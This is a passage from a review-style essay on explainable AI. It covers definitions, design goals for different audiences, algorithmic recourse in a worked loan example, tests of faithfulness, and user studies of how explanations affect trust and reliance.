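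One could object that most of these definitions just move the vagueness from "explanation" to "understanding". Bohlender and Köhl anticipate this objection and reply that understanding is easier to study, and that people who apply the definition should work out what understanding means for their own audience, with help from psychologists where necessary. This is a reasonable answer, but it leaves much of the work of defining explanation to each application, as Gomes and colleagues recommend.

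### Whether the result is a list of design goals

The variables that Leue and colleagues use might have these values for the cancer detector:

| Target group | Explanandum | Context | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oncologists | Why the model flagged this area | Reading one X-ray | Check that the model relies on medical signs |
| Engineers | How the network finds such areas | Maintenance | Find faults |
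| Patients | How often the model is right | Hearing a diagnosis | Decide whether to believe it |
| Regulators | How the whole system performs | Approval | Decide whether hospitals may use it |

This is almost a list of design goals. A developer could have written it after talking to the four audiences, without knowing the definition.

Kücherer, Gerasch and colleagues (2025), in *Elicitation and Documentation of Explainability Requirements in a Medical Information Systems Context*, show the same thing in a real project to build software that uses sensors to work out which stage an operation has reached. They use a sentence with blanks for the addressee, the aspect, the explainer and the context, which are essentially the variables in Chazette and colleagues' definition. One of the project's original requirements was that the software should log meaningful error messages. Filling in the blanks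 turned this into a new requirement, written as a surgeon's request for a visual explanation of errors on a screen connected to the system.

The new requirement names an audience, which the old one didn't, but it also requires the explanation to be "intuitive and understandable" and gives no way to check this. *From Quality Properties to Practice* (2026) lists what a requirement for explanations must specify, including the audience, the context, the form of the explanation, its level of detail and the criteria for accepting it. Most of the definitions have no variables for the last three. A filled-in definition is therefore an incomplete design goal, although the threshold that Bersani and colleagues use supplies one of the missing parts.

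Gomes and colleagues reject a single definition and Chazette and colleagues offer one, but both write down what each audience needs. Developers could receive the same document from either group, so the dispute seems to be about wording. Chazette and colleagues even agree that there is more than one definition of explainability.

A shared template makes results easier to compare. If two teams both state what is being explained and to whom, other researchers can see whether their methods address the same problem. A team can also spot what it forgot by looking for empty blanks. The analyst who tried the template of Kücherer and colleagues found the resulting requirements clearer and more precise, but this is weak evidence because it comes from one person on one project. A standard form for design goals might work just as well.

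The better reason is that a definition can contain conditions that no audience or developer may drop. If the maker of the self-driving car that stops whenever it rains wants only to satisfy passengers, the false story about a red light achieves that goal. Under Merry and colleagues' definition, the story fails for every audience because it is inaccurate. Gomes and colleagues would probably reject it too, since they regard faithfulness as important for any explanation. If so, they also accept a condition that applies to every explanation, and a list of goals that begins with such conditions is hard to tell apart from a definition with variables.

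Researchers still disagree about which conditions belong at the top, and those who favour variables haven't settled the question among themselves. Moshkovitz and colleagues still list among the open challenges a definition of explainability that reflects its purpose and how people will use it. The choice affects cases such as the comparison of labelled X-rays that Gomes and colleagues suggest for patients. Chazette and colleagues count a system's performance among the aspects that people may want explained, so in their view the comparison can explain how accurate the cancer detector is, though not why it gave this patient this diagnosis. For Merry and colleagues, the comparison is at most evidence, because it doesn't describe how any part of the model works.

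## How a list of design goals is built

A *design goal* is a result that an explanation should achieve for a named audience in a given application. A bank that uses a model to judge loan applications might want refused applicants to be able to name something they could change to get a loan. Goals like this are easy to confuse with other kinds of statement about explanations:

| Kind of statement | Example for the bank |
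|---|---|
| Definition | An explanation is information that helps someone understand an output |
| General desirable property | Explanations should be short |
| Design goal | Refused applicants can name a change that would get them a loan |
| Metric | The share of refused applicants who can name such a change in a test |
| Choice of method | Use counterfactual explanations |

A property such as brevity describes the explanation itself, whatever the application, while a goal describes what people can do with it. *Explainability Fact Sheets* (Sokol and Flach, 2020) lists eleven properties that matter to the people who receive explanations, and some of these properties conflict. For example, an explanation should agree with what its audience already believes but also contain something surprising. A goal can help settle such conflicts. If the goal is to show applicants what they can change, an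 applicant who missed three payments needs to hear about them, even if they are unsurprising, because the applicant can start paying on time.

Problems also arise when a metric replaces its goal. If the bank judges its letters by the number of complaints, a letter that discourages people from complaining will look like a success. Similarly, a team that sets out to "provide SHAP values" can do so without helping anyone. According to *GFGE*, neither a readable model nor a plausible explanation produced afterwards automatically meets the recipient's need.

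### Where the goals came from

Gomes and colleagues built on two earlier lists. Ribera and Lapedriza (2019), in *Can we do better explanations?*, collected five reasons for wanting explanations: to verify a system, to improve it, to learn from it, to comply with the law, and to persuade people to adopt it. They noticed that different people have different reasons. Developers want to verify and improve the system, domain experts such as doctors want to learn from it, and the right to an explanation mainly concerns lay users, such as a person refused a loan.

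Ribera and Lapedriza therefore suggest a different kind of explanation and a different test for each group. Developers would inspect the model directly, and the explanations would be tested for whether they cover enough scenarios. Domain experts would ask questions or explore interactive charts, then take tests of comprehension and performance. Lay users would choose among several counterfactuals and fill in a satisfaction questionnaire. The questionnaire is the weakest of these tests, since people can be satisfied with a false explanation.

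Adoption is unusual on this list because, as Ribera and Lapedriza explicitly say, it is a goal of whoever provides the explanation. A hospital may want its doctors to use a diagnostic model, while the doctors want to know when to ignore it.

Mohseni, Zarei and Ragan (2020), in *A Multidisciplinary Survey and Framework for Design and Evaluation of Explainable AI*, reviewed 226 papers and sorted their aims into eight goals for three groups:

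| Group | Goals |
|---|---|
| AI novices | Transparency of the algorithm, trust and reliance, bias mitigation, privacy awareness |
| Data experts, including specialists who analyse data in their own field | Visualising and inspecting models, tuning and selecting them |
| AI experts | Interpretability, debugging |

They matched these goals with five kinds of measurement: people's understanding of the system, their satisfaction, their trust, their performance with the system's help, and the accuracy of the explanations. They warned against using one measurement for several goals.

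Their method has had at least one real trial. Over a year, a team of eight researchers built an assistant that helps ordinary readers spot fake news. The team wanted readers to understand the assistant's predictions and rely on them more. It measured, among other things, how often readers agreed with the assistant and how well they could guess its output. The results also exposed a fault in the model, which was usually more confident when it called a story fake than when it called one true, because the training data were unbalanced. The trial is encouraging, but the team had also helped to develop the method, and Mohseni and colleagues say that further cases are still needed to prove it useful.

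*What Do We Want From Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)?* (Langer, Oster and colleagues, 2021) starts from what people want from the whole system. It lists 29 of these *desiderata*, from acceptance to verification, taken from more than 100 publications. Langer and colleagues assign them to users, developers, affected parties, deployers (who decide where to use a system) and regulators. Where a publication didn't specify who held a desideratum, they mostly relied on common sense. Most of the publications claim without experimental evidence that explanations help to satisfy a desideratum.

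They also describe how an explanation is supposed to work. A method produces information, the information improves someone's understanding of the system, and that understanding helps the person get what they want. A team whose explanation fails can check each step in turn. The method may have produced the wrong information, for example, or a doctor may have had too little time to take it in.

### The six stages

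Gomes and colleagues' procedure has six stages: analysis, negotiation, knowledge extraction, explanation formulation, interface design and evaluation.

During analysis, the team names its audiences, lists goals for each, and pairs the goals with metrics. Gomes and colleagues offer 19 goals as a starting point:

| Audience | Goals |
|---|---|
| End users | Transparency, trust, bias mitigation, privacy awareness, curiosity, safety, interactivity and personalisation |
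| Researchers and domain experts | Inspecting the model, tuning and selecting it, adoption, enlightenment |
| System developers | Verifiability, improvement, debugging, predictability, managing bias and fairness |
| Government regulators | Compliance, accountability |
| Insurers and financers | Evaluation |

"Enlightenment" means advancing human knowledge with patterns the model has found. "Adoption" means developing new technology from the model's ideas, which is quite different from Ribera and Lapedriza's use of the word. Each goal has only a one-line description, so a team still has to work out what, say, transparency requires for its own audience.

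The oncologist in Gomes and colleagues' cancer example doesn't fit well anywhere in the table. Gomes and colleagues use "end users" for the people who receive the decisions, and describe domain experts as people who seek knowledge and want to adopt ideas from the model. None of the four goals for domain experts is clearly about deciding whether to accept a particular diagnosis. Langer and colleagues avoid this gap because their "users" are the doctors, judges and loan officers who act on a system's recommendations.

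The suggested metrics are also incomplete. They fall into four groups: tests of whether people understand the system, signs of satisfaction, measures of performance such as speed, and tests of faithfulness. Gomes and colleagues pair 13 of the 19 goals with at least one group. The other six have no metric, including all four goals for researchers and domain experts. No goal has a pass mark, such as the minimum quality that Bersani and colleagues require.

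In the negotiation stage, the team deals with conflicts between goals. Gomes and colleagues note that a more accurate model may be harder to explain, and that a better explanation may take longer to produce. The team can rank the audiences and drop the less important goal, or look for a compromise, which Gomes and colleagues think is usually more useful. The fake-news team faced a conflict between clarity and faithfulness, and chose to hide words with very low importance scores because readers found them distracting.

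Conflicts between audiences can be harder to resolve. Langer and colleagues mention an experiment in which extra information about an automated hiring system made it seem more transparent but less acceptable. A regulator might welcome this result, but the company using the system would not.

The team also removes unrealistic goals at this stage. For example, Gomes and colleagues think a fairly small decision tree is too simple to explain at several levels of complexity. This is debatable, because a developer could show one person the whole tree and describe a single path through it to another. But they are right to warn more generally that a team may have too many goals for the time available.

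Next, the team decides how much to explain. To justify a predicted house price, it could point to a similar house or derive an equation that approximates the price. If both would satisfy the audience, Gomes and colleagues recommend the one that takes less effort. This is good advice only if the explanation must do more than satisfy people.

Knowledge extraction means collecting information about the data, the features, the model and the steps that connect them. Some systems, such as a self-driving car that must explain its decisions in real time, need explanations built in from the start. For an existing fraud detector that works well, it makes more sense to add an explanation method afterwards. Gomes and colleagues suggest trying LIME first and then comparing it with as many other general-purpose methods as possible. The results may differ, as they did for the model that adds two numbers,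 because each method answers a different question. The team should choose the method that answers the question relevant to its goal.

In the formulation stage, the team combines what it has found and chooses a format. It may also need outside knowledge. For example, a diagnostic model might rely on temperature and heart rate, but the team would need medical knowledge to explain why those symptoms suggest a particular illness.

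Interface design concerns when and how people see the explanation. A system can explain only on request, prompt the user when its confidence is low, or display explanations all the time. Frequent prompts tire people, and users may stop noticing explanations that are always on screen.

Finally, the team tests the explanations against its metrics, returns to earlier stages to fix problems, and adds or removes goals. Gomes and colleagues illustrate the stages with separate examples and don't follow one application from start to finish.

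### Asking who, what and how

Dhar, Brandl and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Technocratic XAI*, organise explanation design around three questions: who needs the explanation, what they need explained, and how to deliver it. They distinguish developers, validators such as auditors, subjects such as patients, and operators, who use a model's outputs to make decisions. The oncologist is an operator.

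Dhar and colleagues apply the questions to an imagined model that estimates whether a patient with chronic heart failure will return to hospital within 30 days. The explanation is for a clinician, must support useful action, and must take few resources to produce. They choose SHAP and show the scores in a bar chart, with a recent emergency admission at +0.24, low sodium at +0.18 and high blood pressure at +0.15. A sentence below the chart repeats the first two reasons but replaces high blood pressure with several earlier readmissions. A simple test of faithfulness would have shown that earlier readmissions are not among the chart's top factors.

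More seriously, the scores don't show the clinician what to do. Nobody can undo an emergency admission, and low sodium may be only a sign of a worse illness. The requirement to support action was there from the start but had little influence on the choice of method. Dhar and colleagues' guide to methods does suggest counterfactuals for operators, though they call its suggestions only starting points. A pass mark, such as clinicians choosing a suitable treatment more often with the explanation than without it, would have made the mismatch easier to notice. Dhar and colleagues recommend evaluating explanations, but the example has no pass mark.

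### A loan-scoring model

The following example applies the procedure to an imaginary bank. All the numbers, including the pass marks, are illustrative.

The bank's model estimates the chance that an applicant will fail to repay, and the bank refuses anyone above 10%. One applicant is 24 years old, has three active loans and asks for €12,000. The model estimates her risk at 13%, so the bank refuses. Her estimated risk would be 9% if she had two active loans or if she were 35, and exactly 10% if she had asked for €8,340.

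The bank sets two goals for each of three audiences:

| Audience | Goal | Explanation | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant | Name a change within her control that would lead to approval | A letter with two or three counterfactuals | 80 of 100 test readers name a suitable change, and the model approves 95 of 100 applications with the suggested changes |
| Applicant | Notice when the bank has used wrong information | A list of the model's inputs in plain words | Readers find 85 of 100 planted errors |
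| Developer | Find inputs that the model uses only because of quirks in the training data | Feature attributions for many applications, with similar training cases | Developers find 8 of 10 planted faults |
| Developer | Predict how the model will treat unusual applications | Charts of how the estimated risk changes with each input | Developers predict 40 of 50 decisions correctly |
| Regulator | Tell whether the model treats equally reliable men and women differently | A report on approvals and errors for each sex | Reviewers judge 9 of 10 test models correctly, half of them deliberately biased |
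| Regulator | Reconstruct any past decision | A log of inputs, outputs, model versions and changes by staff | The log reproduces all 200 decisions in a random sample |

The letter mentions repaying a loan and asking for less money, but not the applicant's age. Sokol and Flach use a similar banking example to show that people prefer explanations they can act on. The bank also has to test whether the advice works. Repaying a loan would use some of the applicant's savings, and savings may also affect the model's estimate, so the bank must rerun the model with the loan repaid and the savings reduced.

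The list of inputs is included because people want to understand a model's data as well as its behaviour. *The Feature Understandability Scale for Human-Centred Explainable AI* (2025) draws this finding from several earlier studies. An applicant can't correct an entry such as "credit utilisation" if she doesn't know what it means.

For the developers' second goal, half of the 50 test applications should be ones that the model approves. If it approved 40 of them, a developer could reach the pass mark by predicting "approved" every time.

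The first conflict is between the applicant, who wants exact advice, and the bank, which doesn't want people to work out its thresholds and game the model. Sokol and Flach suggest giving vague thresholds or a general direction, such as "slightly more". But "ask for slightly less" would be poor advice for an applicant who needs to ask for €3,660 less. The bank could instead round down and tell her that it would approve €8,000. As long as a smaller loan never raises the estimated risk, she can rely on this figure without learning the exact threshold. Someone who collected many such letters could still learn a lot about the model, so the bank should also limit how many each person can request.

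The developers' goal conflicts with the need for a fast response. Methods such as LIME often run a model hundreds of times to explain one prediction. Suppose the attributions take 20 seconds per application, but the bank's website must respond within two. The bank can give its decision immediately and calculate attributions overnight for a sample of 1,000 applications, which takes about five and a half hours. The developers lose little because they are looking for patterns across many cases.

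The regulator's first goal conflicts with applicants' privacy, since the bank can't compare men and women without knowing each applicant's gender. An outside auditor could ask applicants for this information, keep it from the bank's staff and publish only totals. Some applicants won't answer, so the auditor should also publish the response rate. Credit law may limit these choices or add other goals.

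Suppose only 62 of 100 readers can name a suitable change after reading the first version of the letter. Interviews show that many didn't realise a store card counted as a loan. The bank rewrites that sentence and tests the letter on new readers, and 84 of 100 succeed.

### Goals that an explanation cannot achieve

Some entries in Gomes and colleagues' table describe the system rather than an explanation. One goal for end users is that the system's decisions "are not biased", and another is protection from its mistakes. Even a perfect explanation of a biased model does not make the model less biased. Mohseni and colleagues state the first goal more carefully: explanations can help people inspect a system for bias.

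Langer and colleagues give the best reply by distinguishing two ways of satisfying a desideratum. It is *substantially* satisfied if the system has the property that someone wants, such as fairness, and *epistemically* satisfied if that person can tell whether, and how far, the system has it. Explanations can contribute to the epistemic satisfaction of every desideratum, but to the substantial satisfaction of only some. A doctor who understands a recommendation can make a more independent decision, so the explanation itself increases the doctor's autonomy. But an explanation can help make a system more ethical only if someone acts on what it reveals.

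Most of the doubtful entries can therefore stay on the list in a different form. For example, the bank wants regulators to be able to tell whether the model is biased. An explanation that lets them correctly find bias meets this goal, even though the model itself is faulty. Gomes and colleagues' metrics fit this reading, since they would assess bias mitigation by testing how well users understand the system.

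The drawback of this solution is that a bank could meet every goal on the rewritten list with an unfair model, so it needs a separate requirement for fairness. Understanding a system better can also make people trust it less, which is a failure if the goal is simply trust. Whether trust should be a goal at all is a separate question.

### Audiences that overlap and vary

The groups can overlap. A loan officer may apply for a loan at the same bank, and a developer may be asked to audit a model. Mohseni and colleagues call their three groups a matter of organisational convenience, and Langer and colleagues point out that one person can belong to several classes.

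Overlap between audiences does little harm if the team defines them by what people need to do. The loan officer needs one explanation when she judges a customer's application and another when the bank refuses her own application. Dhar and colleagues recommend something similar, because people with different job titles often have the same goal.

Differences within an audience are harder to handle. In the hospital example, Dhar and colleagues contrast a senior cardiologist with an overworked junior doctor, who may have less time for an explanation and a different level of trust in automation. A single pass mark for the whole group can hide such differences. If 80 of 100 applicants understand the bank's letter, those 80 might be all 70 fluent readers and only 10 of the other 30. The bank can set a separate pass mark for less fluent readers if it thinks to test them separately.

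### When the list is complete and who writes it

None of these lists includes a way to tell when it is complete. Langer and colleagues expect new desiderata to appear, and warn that they may have missed whole classes of people because their categories come mostly from computer science. Gomes and colleagues see the open-endedness as an advantage because a team can start with a few goals and revise them later.

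Asking people what they want is of limited help. *Evaluating RE Practices for Explainability* (2026), a study of requirements engineering with Daimler Truck, notes that people often struggle to say what they need explained. They also tend to say yes when asked whether they want an explanation, because the disadvantages don't occur to them, according to the guideline *From Quality Properties to Practice*. In an industrial case study reported in the same guideline, interviews revealed the most distinct needs for the time spent, while surveys collected the most needs overall but with more repetition.

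A team could stop when further interviews produce no new goals, but this would show only that the people it chose had nothing more to add. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) recommends consulting representative samples of everyone with a stake in the system. Its reason, much like Gomes and colleagues', is that no detailed definition of explainability is easy to reuse.

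Consulting every audience doesn't settle who decides which goals to include. If the developers rank the audiences, they can drop an applicant's goal whenever it conflicts with the bank's. Dhar and colleagues point out that designing the hospital explanation around the clinician risks leaving out the patient, whom the decision affects most. But an audience's wishes don't automatically belong on the list. Langer and colleagues describe people who ask why they scored badly on a hiring test, when the answer might let future candidates cheat. These researchers would judge disputed goals by moral theories and the law, which rule out some demands but don't determine whether 80 or 95 of 100 applicants should understand a letter.

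The best defence of the lists is that engineers write requirements for bridges and software without proving them complete, and correct them when something goes wrong. This works only if the people affected can report problems and the team has to respond. Gomes and colleagues let a team remove goals during evaluation if they no longer seem necessary. A team that has just failed a test therefore has a motive to decide that the goal it failed is unnecessary. The bank could guard against this by fixing its pass marks before testing, publishing its reasons for dropping any goal, and giving applicants' representatives a chance to object.

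## Defining and testing each goal separately

A list of design goals specifies what an explanation is for, but developers can't always use it to check whether a particular explanation is correct. Suppose the bank's developers want to find inputs that the loan model uses only because of quirks in the training data. One method gives the applicant's postcode a high score, and another gives it a score near zero. Both methods are meant for this goal, so the developers can't tell from the goal which score is wrong.

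Some researchers therefore want a separate formal definition for each goal. Like Gomes and colleagues, they don't expect one definition to serve everyone, but they think a goal written in ordinary words is only a start.

### From a need to a formal problem

Haufe and colleagues object that XAI researchers usually invent an algorithm first and look for uses afterwards. LIME's inventors, for example, never defined which features it ought to highlight. Whatever LIME highlights then counts as important by definition, so nobody can show it is wrong.

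Their alternative has six steps:

1. Find out what information people need, for example through interviews and questionnaires.
2. Turn these needs into formal requirements and precisely stated problems.
3. Design methods that solve the problems.
4. Analyse mathematically whether the methods meet the requirements.
5. Test the methods on data for which researchers already know the correct explanation.
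6. Improve other qualities, such as robustness.

Gomes and colleagues also begin with people's needs. Haufe and colleagues mainly add the second step, where someone has to write down what would make an explanation wrong. This makes the fifth step possible. In one benchmark, researchers added artificial lesions to MRI scans of the brain, so they knew which areas a correct heatmap should highlight. Robustness comes last because a method that gives the same wrong answer every time is still perfectly robust.

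Haufe and colleagues treat "explanation" as an umbrella term for giving people information and accept that an explanation can be correct in several senses. They argue that no current method can serve a regulator checking for bias, a doctor checking a clinical model and a developer removing unused inputs all at once.

The weak point of the process is that a team can precisely define the wrong problem. Haufe and colleagues concede that nobody can formally prove that a formal definition matches what people wanted, and recommend that teams with members from several professions seek a consensus. Some of the old disagreement about what an explanation is will reappear inside these teams, but it should be easier to resolve there because a team can ask the people who need the explanation.

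Moshkovitz and colleagues make a similar case but insist less on mathematics. They accept a problem statement that relies partly on human judgement. Their checklist for XAI papers has five questions:

- Does the paper precisely define its goal, given the intended use and audience?
- Could an experiment refute its main claim?
- Does it test faithfulness in a way that suits the goal?
- Does it describe a concrete real-world use?
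- Does it test the explanations on people in the intended setting?

A paper that offers only a convincing picture does not answer the question about faithfulness, and a vague claim such as "helps trust" does not answer the one about use. For each criterion, Moshkovitz and colleagues point to earlier papers that meet it, but they say there may be no paper that meets all five.

They also consider the objection that researchers learn faster by trying out methods, as in deep learning, where the methods came before the theory. They reply that deep-learning researchers could see their progress because predictions became more accurate, while XAI researchers have no such signal. This is a good reply, but it supports clear tests more than formal definitions, because deep-learning researchers could measure accuracy without a theory of why their methods worked.

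### Advice on what to change

*Algorithmic recourse* is advice on what a person could change to get a different outcome from a model. An applicant who is refused a loan, for instance, wants to know what she can do to get it. Recourse is one of the best examples of an informal need that researchers have turned into a precise problem.

A minimal counterfactual is a first attempt at a formal definition. It can be faithful to the model and still useless, for instance if it requires a 24-year-old applicant to be 35. Researchers can fix this by allowing only changes within the applicant's control.

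Another problem is that one change often causes others. Karimi and co-authors, whose work Haufe and colleagues hold up as an example, therefore look for the cheapest action instead of the smallest change to the input. In simplified form, the problem is

$$A^*=\arg\min_{A\in\mathcal{F}}\ \text{cost}(A)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \kappa(x_A)\neq\kappa(x)$$

Here *x* is the applicant's present input, κ is the model's decision, and *F* is the set of actions available to her. *x*ₐ is what her input would become after action *A*, including all side effects. Calculating it requires a structural causal model, a set of equations that describe how each variable depends on the others.

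The example of the bank's applicant shows why the side effects matter (the numbers are again illustrative). With two loans instead of three, her estimated risk would fall from 13% to 9%, below the bank's limit of 10%. But paying off a loan would take €3,000 from her savings. If the model adds half a percentage point for every €1,000 of savings lost, her estimated risk would be 10.5%, and the bank would refuse her again.

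The causal version avoids this mistake. If her risk falls steadily as the amount she asks for falls, she could pay off the loan and ask for about €610 less, or keep the loan and ask for €3,660 less. Measured in euros, the first plan costs her €3,610 in all, slightly less than the second. She might still prefer the second if she needs her savings for emergencies. The formula needs a cost for each action, but only she knows how much of a burden each would be. The bank could get around this by offering several options, which Moshkovitz and colleagues recommend as a simple way to let people act on explanations.

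Writing the problem down formally also led Karimi and co-authors to discover that recourse generally requires perfect knowledge of the causal model. Nobody can work out that model from observational data alone, and people rarely know it in practice. They then developed methods that need only partial knowledge. This result is strong evidence for the formal approach, because "tell applicants what they can change" sounds like something any bank could do with the data it already has.

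Even in the formal version, following the advice may change the model's decision but not the outcome that the model predicts, as with other counterfactuals. The applicant could then get her loan without becoming more likely to repay it. The formula also doesn't cover whether she understands the advice, or whether the bank will still be using the same model by the time she has followed it.

### Guarantees, metrics and people

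Moshkovitz and colleagues describe three levels of testing: a mathematical guarantee, an automated metric and a study with people. The bank could use all three to test its letters to refused applicants.

A guarantee is a proof that a method has some property under stated assumptions. For example, the bank's promise to approve €8,000 depends on a smaller loan never raising the estimated risk, which the developers might be able to prove. A proof would cover every applicant, including those nobody has tested, but it can't show that anyone understands the letter.

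An automated metric is a score that software can calculate, such as the share of applications that the model approves after the suggested changes. Calculating it takes few resources and is easy to repeat whenever the model changes.

A study with people measures whether the intended audience can use the explanation, for example to name a change that would lead to approval. It is the most direct test of this goal, but also the slowest and most expensive. Moshkovitz and colleagues want such studies to measure how well people perform a task, not whether they find an explanation plausible or satisfying.

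They also want researchers to check that a metric predicts how people perform before relying on it. Suppose the bank scores letters by length and cuts them from 200 words to 80. If readers of the shorter letters are no better at naming a suitable change, length is a poor metric for this goal. Only 35.3% of the practitioners surveyed by Moshkovitz and colleagues used any existing metrics, and practitioners may have good reason to be wary of them.

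Dembinsky and colleagues found 362 publications that introduced automated metrics for explanations, and sorted the metrics into 41 groups. Eighteen groups measure faithfulness directly, and another three measure it partly. Others measure whether an explanation is short, whether it matches human expectations, or whether similar cases get similar explanations.

Few of these metrics have a threshold for a good score. Dembinsky and colleagues suggest comparing an explanation's score with that of a random or very simple one. This shows whether a method does better than that baseline, but not whether it is good enough for an oncologist.

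They also warn against judging a method by the quality it was built to maximise. Methods that generate counterfactuals often search for the one closest to the original input, so a high score for closeness is unsurprising.

### Why tests of faithfulness disagree

Researchers test faithfulness in several ways, although it sounds like a single property. Suppose a nurse and a doctor each record every patient's fever, and their entries always agree. A diagnostic model uses only the nurse's entry. A feature attribution correctly gives the nurse's entry a high score and the doctor's entry zero.

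One common test deletes a feature that the attribution marks as important and checks whether the model gets worse. The model does get worse without the nurse's entry, so the attribution passes. Another test also removes the feature from the training data and trains a new model. The new model learns to use the doctor's entry and is just as accurate, so the attribution fails.

Both results are correct. Deletion shows whether this model uses the nurse's entry, and retraining shows whether a model could do without it. An investigator who wants to know why the model made a particular diagnosis should use deletion, while a hospital that wants to stop collecting one of the entries should retrain.

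Deletion can also give the wrong answer. If the model detects a fever from either entry, deleting one changes nothing, even though the model uses both. But a suppressor variable passes the test, as X₂ did in the model that adds two numbers.

A third test replaces the model's learned weights with random numbers. If the explanation stays the same, it can't depend on anything the model learned. Haufe and colleagues note that heatmaps often resemble the output of simple edge detectors, which mark the outlines in a picture without using the model. Such a heatmap would fail the randomisation test, but it might still do fairly well on a deletion test if the outlines happen to surround the objects the model uses.

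The most frequently proposed approach, with 119 references in the review by Dembinsky and colleagues, compares explanations with a known correct answer. If people supplied that answer by marking the parts of an image they consider relevant, the test mostly measures agreement with people. For example, Gilpin and colleagues mention a heatmap that highlights the hospital's name on a cancer image. The heatmap accurately reflects a faulty model, but it would score badly against a doctor's markings. Artificial data avoid this problem, though they can't reproduce everything that happens in a real hospital.

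With so many tests available, researchers can also choose the one that makes their method look best. A team can prevent this by choosing a test that fits its goal before seeing any results.

### Experiments that measure more than one goal

An explanation can achieve one goal and fail at another with the same people. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues showed this in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), which reports experiments with 3,800 participants. Participants estimated the prices of New York flats with help from a model that used either two features or eight. Some could see how the model calculated its prediction, and others saw only the result.

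Participants who could see inside the two-feature model were better at predicting its output, so they understood it better in at least one sense. But they didn't follow its predictions more closely. People who could see inside a model were also worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to deal with.

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Bansal and colleagues gave people an AI assistant that was about as accurate as they were. The assistant improved their decisions, but adding explanations did not improve them further. The explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation "regardless of its correctness" (quoted in Haufe and colleagues).

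Experiments with explanations written by large language models have found much the same. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), people relied more on an AI's predictions when they also saw explanations, but their decisions were not meaningfully more accurate. Much of the extra reliance was on wrong predictions. Participants who saw only the prediction were better at telling right predictions from wrong ones. This comparison was exploratory, so another experiment should test it.

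*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) compared several kinds of help on visual reasoning puzzles. People working alone solved 24.6% of them. They solved between 53.5% and 60.5% when given an AI's prediction, either by itself or with a written explanation, a heatmap or the AI's estimated probability of being right. The prediction accounted for most of the gain, and the study found no statistical evidence that any of the additions improved accuracy further.

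The additions may still have affected how people used the AI:

| Addition to the prediction | Agreed when the AI was right | Recovered when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Written explanation | 84.2% | 16.2% |
| Estimated probability | 75.8% | 37.5% |

Whether written explanations or probabilities work better depends on how often the AI is right. Suppose "recovered" means that people found the right answer themselves, and that the rates stay the same as the AI's accuracy changes. With an AI that is right 60% of the time, people would answer 57% of questions correctly with written explanations and 60% with probabilities. With an AI that is right 90% of the time, they would answer 77% and 72% correctly. The two would be equal when the AI is right about 72% of the time. This estimate is rough, because the experiment reported the difference in recovery descriptively and people might behave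 differently with a better AI. But it shows why a team should report both rates and not just overall accuracy.

### Whether tailored explanations work better

The case for separate goals rests partly on the belief that explanations work better when developers tailor them to an audience. To test this properly, researchers would give each audience both its own explanation and one meant for another audience, then compare how well people perform a task with each. Recent studies have done only parts of such a test.

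Donoso-Guzmán, Sirka Kacafírková and colleagues (2025) reviewed 82 user studies in *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare*. The studies most often measured understanding (33) and trust (about 30), while 23 measured task performance and 11 measured satisfaction. Only two measured reliance, but the reviewers defined it narrowly as willingness to hand control to the machine and didn't count studies of how often people changed their decisions after seeing an explanation.

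Seventeen of the studies measured understanding only by asking people whether they understood. This is weak evidence, because people tend to overestimate their understanding. In one study, experts found the charts easy to read and could pick out the most influential features, but didn't understand how the model worked.

The review contains few clear results on tailoring. Most of the studies involved people with medical training, and only three examined how people with a particular health condition dealt with explanations. Four compared more and less experienced clinicians' performance, with mixed results. In one, the most experienced clinicians gained the most from explanations, while the least experienced did worse with them than with the AI alone. If this result holds up, giving all doctors the same explanation could make some of them perform worse. But many of the studies were small, with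 16 or fewer participants in 21 of the 41 purely quantitative ones.

Musicco, Lombardi and colleagues (2026), in *Who Are You Explaining To?*, tested tailoring more directly. Their system takes the SHAP scores for a prediction of diabetes or stroke risk and uses language models to write separate texts for patients, clinicians and data scientists. Three other language models, acting as judges, matched every text to its intended audience. The judges also ranked texts from 14 versions of this and other systems, and the patient texts came first for patients but scored far below average for data scientists.

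These results show that the texts differ in ways a language model can recognise, but not that the texts help people. Musicco and colleagues also asked 15 people, five for each audience, to rate six texts from 1 to 5. The average ratings for understandability were 4.7 from clinicians, 4.2 from patients and 3.9 from data scientists. However, each group saw only the texts written for it and had no other version to compare them with. The "patients" were people without medical or technical training, and nobody had to use the texts to make a decision.

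Tailoring also reduced faithfulness. Software checked whether each text correctly described which features raised or lowered the predicted risk. The texts for clinicians and data scientists scored 1.00, and those for patients scored 0.70. One draft for patients listed high blood pressure among the reasons for a positive prediction, although it had lowered the predicted risk. The system detected this mistake and triggered a revision. The software may have missed some effects that the patient texts only implied, but patient texts from a simple prompt scored 0.99 on the same test.

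The patient texts also moved features that people can change, such as body mass index, up the list by an average of 0.62 places. This may suit a patient who wants to know what to do, but it shows less accurately which features most affected the model's output. A team that tailors explanations needs to decide in advance which of these distortions it will allow.

In *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?*, Smith, Chopra and colleagues (2026) surveyed 250 users of generative AI, 94 people who build it and 56 policymakers about what they want. The groups had much the same priorities, with accuracy and privacy at the top. They differed more on whether current practices reflected their needs very well: 28% of users said so, compared with 53% of builders and 49% of policymakers.

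Everyone considered the same everyday task and chose the three features that would help most. Sources, explanations and a measure of the AI's confidence were the most popular in every group, though 72% of users chose sources, compared with only 48% of builders. Each group then considered a more serious task related to its role. When users imagined asking about their health, the share who wanted to know the system's limits rose from 12% to 44%. Builders became more interested in topics like audits and training data when they imagined choosing between models.

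This suggests that teams should tailor explanations to tasks at least as much as to job titles. The survey can't fully separate the two, because each group had a different serious task. It also measured what people say they want, and an explanation that meets a stated wish may not improve decisions. The gap in satisfaction is still useful evidence, though part of it may come from builders knowing where to look. Only 32% of users had heard of model cards, the documents that describe a model's performance and limits, compared with 76% of builders.

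### Trust and reliance

Many developers treat trust as a goal in itself. Gomes and colleagues list it as a goal for end users, and 58.8% of the people Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed had used explanations to increase it. But an explanation can increase trust even when the model hasn't improved. Gilpin and colleagues call a system that is "trusted but not trustworthy" a new kind of dark pattern, a design that tricks people into acting against their own goals.

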